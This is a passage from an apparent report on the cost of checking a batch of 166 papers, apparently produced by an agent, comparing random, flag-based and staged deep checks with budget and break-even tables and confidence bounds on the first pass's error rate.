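The final plan costs almost the same as 17 random checks but finds 19 flawed papers instead of five. On its own, it gives no reliable information about the papers it leaves out. Ten random checks among the 120 papers that passed or that the person cleared would add $33,600 at full price and raise the overhead to 49%. To estimate the error rate for the whole batch, the checker would also have to give the less important flagged papers some chance of being selected.

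The saving from checking in stages is plausible but depends on the claim. In the earlier example with a clear 1-point gain, stopping early reduced the average from 16 seeds per method to about seven. The baseline still needed 20 tuning trials, so the whole check fell from 52 runs to 34, a saving of 35%. A claim of a small gain would save less. A checker can also tune the baseline first and skip the new seeds if tuning removes the lead.

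Sharing tuned baselines helps less in this batch than in the example of 20 claims on one task. The 166 papers cover 67 topics, an average of about 2.5 papers per topic, and the largest topics have 13. Even if all papers on a topic could use the same baseline, the average check would fall only from 30 runs to about 15. Sampling removes much of that reduction, because a paper among the 43 sampled will often be the only one on its topic. The checker could sample whole topics instead, but papers on the same topic may have the same faults, so the estimate of the error rate would be less precise.

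### Where the plan stops being affordable

Suppose the organisation can spend at most half as much on checking as it spent on the papers. The next table gives the highest r at which each of the four original designs fits that budget.

| Design | 10% of papers flawed | 28% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All flagged papers | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
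| Random tenth | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Designs that follow up on flags cost more as flaws become more common, because the first pass flags more papers. At r = 3, only the random tenth fits the budget at any of these flaw rates.

The overhead also falls as the batch grows. At r = 3, estimating the flawed share to within 5 points has an overhead of 195% for 166 papers but 9% for 10,000. An organisation that produces many similar papers can therefore measure their error rate even when it lacks the compute to find most of the flawed ones.

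A deep check of a paper pays for itself on average when π × L is greater than the check's price, where π is the share of such papers that are flawed and L is the amount each flawed paper would waste. The table gives the smallest L that meets this condition at r = 3.

| Flawed papers in the batch | Paper chosen at random | Flagged paper | Paper that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33,600 | $12,000 | $133,000 |
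| 28% | $12,100 | $5,800 | $42,000 |
| 50% | $6,700 | $4,300 | $17,700 |

At r = 0.1, every figure is one-thirtieth as large, so at a flaw rate of 28% a random check is worth its cost if a flawed paper would waste at least about $400. The thresholds assume that finding the flaw prevents the whole loss. If people ignore two-thirds of failed checks, each threshold triples.

Few papers in a batch like this are likely to put $42,000 at risk, so deep checks on papers that passed will rarely save more money than they cost by finding faults. The organisation has to justify them by what they show about the first pass's reliability. If ten such checks find one flawed paper, the organisation can be 95% confident that no more than about 38 of the 100 papers that passed are flawed. Pooling the random checks from several batches would give a more precise estimate, provided that neither the agent nor the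 first pass changes much between batches.
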